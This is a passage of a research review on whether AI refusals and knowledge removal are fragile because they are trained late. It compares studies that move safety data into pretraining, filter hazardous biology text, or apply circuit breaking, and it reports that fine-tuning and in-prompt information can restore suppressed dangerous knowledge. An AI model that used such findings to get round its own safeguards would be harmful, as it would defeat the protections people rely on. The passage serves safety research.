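Even if refusals consistently failed before knowledge, the reason might not be that they were trained later. Late stages are also shorter and narrower than pretraining, and often use a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower, according to Jain and colleagues. A behaviour that was trained only briefly and changed the weights only slightly could be fragile no matter when it was learned.

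Refusal is also an exception to a general habit of answering, since most requests in a typical set of instructions get a helpful reply. In Bullinaria's small network, exceptions failed before regular items unless the exceptions were very frequent, and damaged language models tend to fall back on common answers. If refusal follows the same pattern, damage should make a model answer more requests of every kind, as it seems to have done in Qwen.

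A refusal may also depend on only a small part of the response. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, cite evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens. If so, a small disturbance at the start could turn a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar's results are loosely consistent with this, since the models that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways.

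In studies that varied the order of late training stages, refusals learned last were not generally weaker. Yu and colleagues usually found refusals hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained in two stages, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to decline questions they could not answer. When the safety stage came first, the models still refused unsafe requests after the second stage, but they lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers. This is weak evidence that early safety training lasts, because the second stage also rewarded refusing and may have reinforced the earlier training.

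### Moving safety data earlier

Moving safety data into pretraining separates timing more directly from the other properties of late training. Sam and colleagues did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The researchers added these data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. All the models later received the same instruction tuning, which included some refusals.

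With ordinary sampling, models given safety data from the 20% or 60% mark were safer than those given it from the start, both before and after instruction tuning. This counts against the idea that early learning entrenches a behavior. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. The models that started at 20% had the most robust safety after this stage.

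Starting earliest worked best only with one method of generating text. Sam and colleagues had taught the models to predict a tag in harmful passages, and the method discards continuations that seem likely to lead to that tag. It depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, so it makes sense that longer exposure helped.

An earlier start also meant more safety data. The training mixture included it for 600 billion tokens in one model, 480 billion in another and 240 billion in a third. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter separately from amount, because more data did not consistently make the models safer. But the models might also be safest with some intermediate amount of safety data, and results from three starting points can't distinguish that from an effect of timing.

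Once safety data entered the mixture, it stayed until the end of pretraining, so the experiment varied when the models first saw the data, not how recently they had last seen it. The experiment also did not include compression, so it doesn't show whether introducing safety data early protects refusals from damage that involves no further training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on text about good or bad AI behavior at different points in pretraining. Two models trained on the same 500 million tokens of this text, one during the last 9% of pretraining and the other during the last 1%. A third trained on such text throughout. Before any later training, adding the text late changed the models' behavior most. After later training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on them only in the last 1%.

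Late examples therefore had the strongest immediate effect, but that advantage did not last, much as in Rubruck and colleagues' small networks. The remaining two-point gap slightly favors spreading the examples throughout pretraining, but it is far from showing that models lose first what they learned last.

### Removing knowledge or never teaching it

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining instead of suppressing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text on areas of biology that could help someone cause harm. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. On questions without listed options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they had about as much general knowledge as an unfiltered model.

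O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful topics no longer produce the usual internal activity. Both worked about equally well at first. After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, however, models with circuit breaking soon answered the biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The text was unrelated to the questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

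The filtered models learned little from up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of directly relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. With enough training, the filtered models might catch up with unfiltered ones, as the model that had never seen plot twists caught up with the others in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

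This comparison separates suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model with circuit breaking learned the biology and then learned to suppress it, while the filtered model learned neither. The quick return of the suppressed biology still fits the idea that late training changes older capabilities only slightly.

The filtered models could still answer the questions when a prompt contained the missing information. Circuit breaking made this harder, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack.

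Filtering training data is less useful for teaching a behavior such as refusing. Before instruction tuning, the least safe of Sam and colleagues' models was the one trained only on safe text. Its training data had fewer harmful passages than the other models' data, but it also lacked their examples of how to respond to a harmful request.
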